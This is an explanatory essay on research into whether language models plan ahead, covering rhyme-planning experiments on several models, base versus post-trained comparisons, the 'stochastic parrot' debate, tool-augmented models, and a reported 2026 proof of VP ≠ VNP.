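The best-known evidence of such a mechanism comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. When the researchers asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the network's activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

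The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". They also inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, usually changing the earlier words to fit. For example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, so the planned word shaped the whole line from that point.

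Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. They also say that the examples they present are successes, and that their method gives satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study shows that a chat model can plan a rhyme, but not whether pretraining or post-training produced the ability, because it doesn't include a comparison with the base model.

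Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in both base and post-trained versions where available. Post-trained models generally rhymed better than their base versions. In one test, the researchers took the second line of a couplet that a model had written, removed its last word, hid the first line and had the model fill in the gap. Every model, base or post-trained, restored the original rhyme word more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line were already leading toward it. Pretraining alone can therefore produce some planning, although recent base models may have been trained on chatbot text.

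*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers took 60 short programming tasks that the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, and could tell how it had solved 24 of them. It planned a later token in 13 and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the base model had planned toward both the right formula and a wrong one, and it gave the right answer when the researchers suppressed the wrong plan. They conclude that post-training refines planning but doesn't create it, though 13 tasks in one small model are limited evidence.

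Chat models don't always plan ahead. Given the carrot line, the post-trained Gemma model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found that features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested post-trained Qwen-3 models and counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word caused both that word and the words leading up to it. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly before words such as "accountant", and removing the features for the planned word made it do worse. In couplets, even the large models often identified a rhyme early but did not use it to choose the words leading up to it.

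These results partly conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, who found planning in every model. But Maar and colleagues looked for a statistical pull toward a family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a particular word shaping the line. Hanna and Ameisen also warn against inferring a plan just because a program can read a future word from a model's internal activity. For example, a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future output but needs no plan. This caution applies to part of *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which found clear information about the coming rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested.

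Hanna and Ameisen's experiments also show that next-token habits can persist after post-training, so a model may favor common wording even when it can work out the right answer. The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a" over the less common "an". Some larger ones could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen cite 2024 work by McCoy and others for the related finding that models are often better at tasks that probably appeared in their pretraining data.

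### Does predicting text imply slight abilities?

Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan as a defender of the next-token description. Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that these models do next-token prediction, but finds it notable that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the models have not seen before. On this view, the description is correct, but it doesn't mean the models' abilities must be small.

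Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" is different from calling it autocomplete. Bender, Gebru and others introduced the phrase in 2021 for the idea that language models have no knowledge of what their text means, even though people can interpret it. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow from next-token prediction, since a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to their meaning. They suspect that the dispute depends largely on whether the ways people use words together can amount to meaning. RLHF mostly adds information about which texts people prefer, so someone who accepts the parrot argument for base models has little reason to drop it for chat models. The argument doesn't settle which problems either kind of model can solve.

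A model's abilities also depend on the system around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Codex still predicted each token in the mechanical sense, but some of the tokens formed requests to a database, and the results came back as new text for the model to use.

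In November 2026, models that write one token at a time proved VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, was whether certain quantities that are easy to define, such as the permanent of a table of numbers, take an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to compute. The proofs show that these quantities do, and a computer program can check versions of the proofs line by line.

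Pretraining supplies much of the mathematics behind a result like this, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks can reward a correct step that no human rater would have recognized as correct, so human feedback is not the main explanation.
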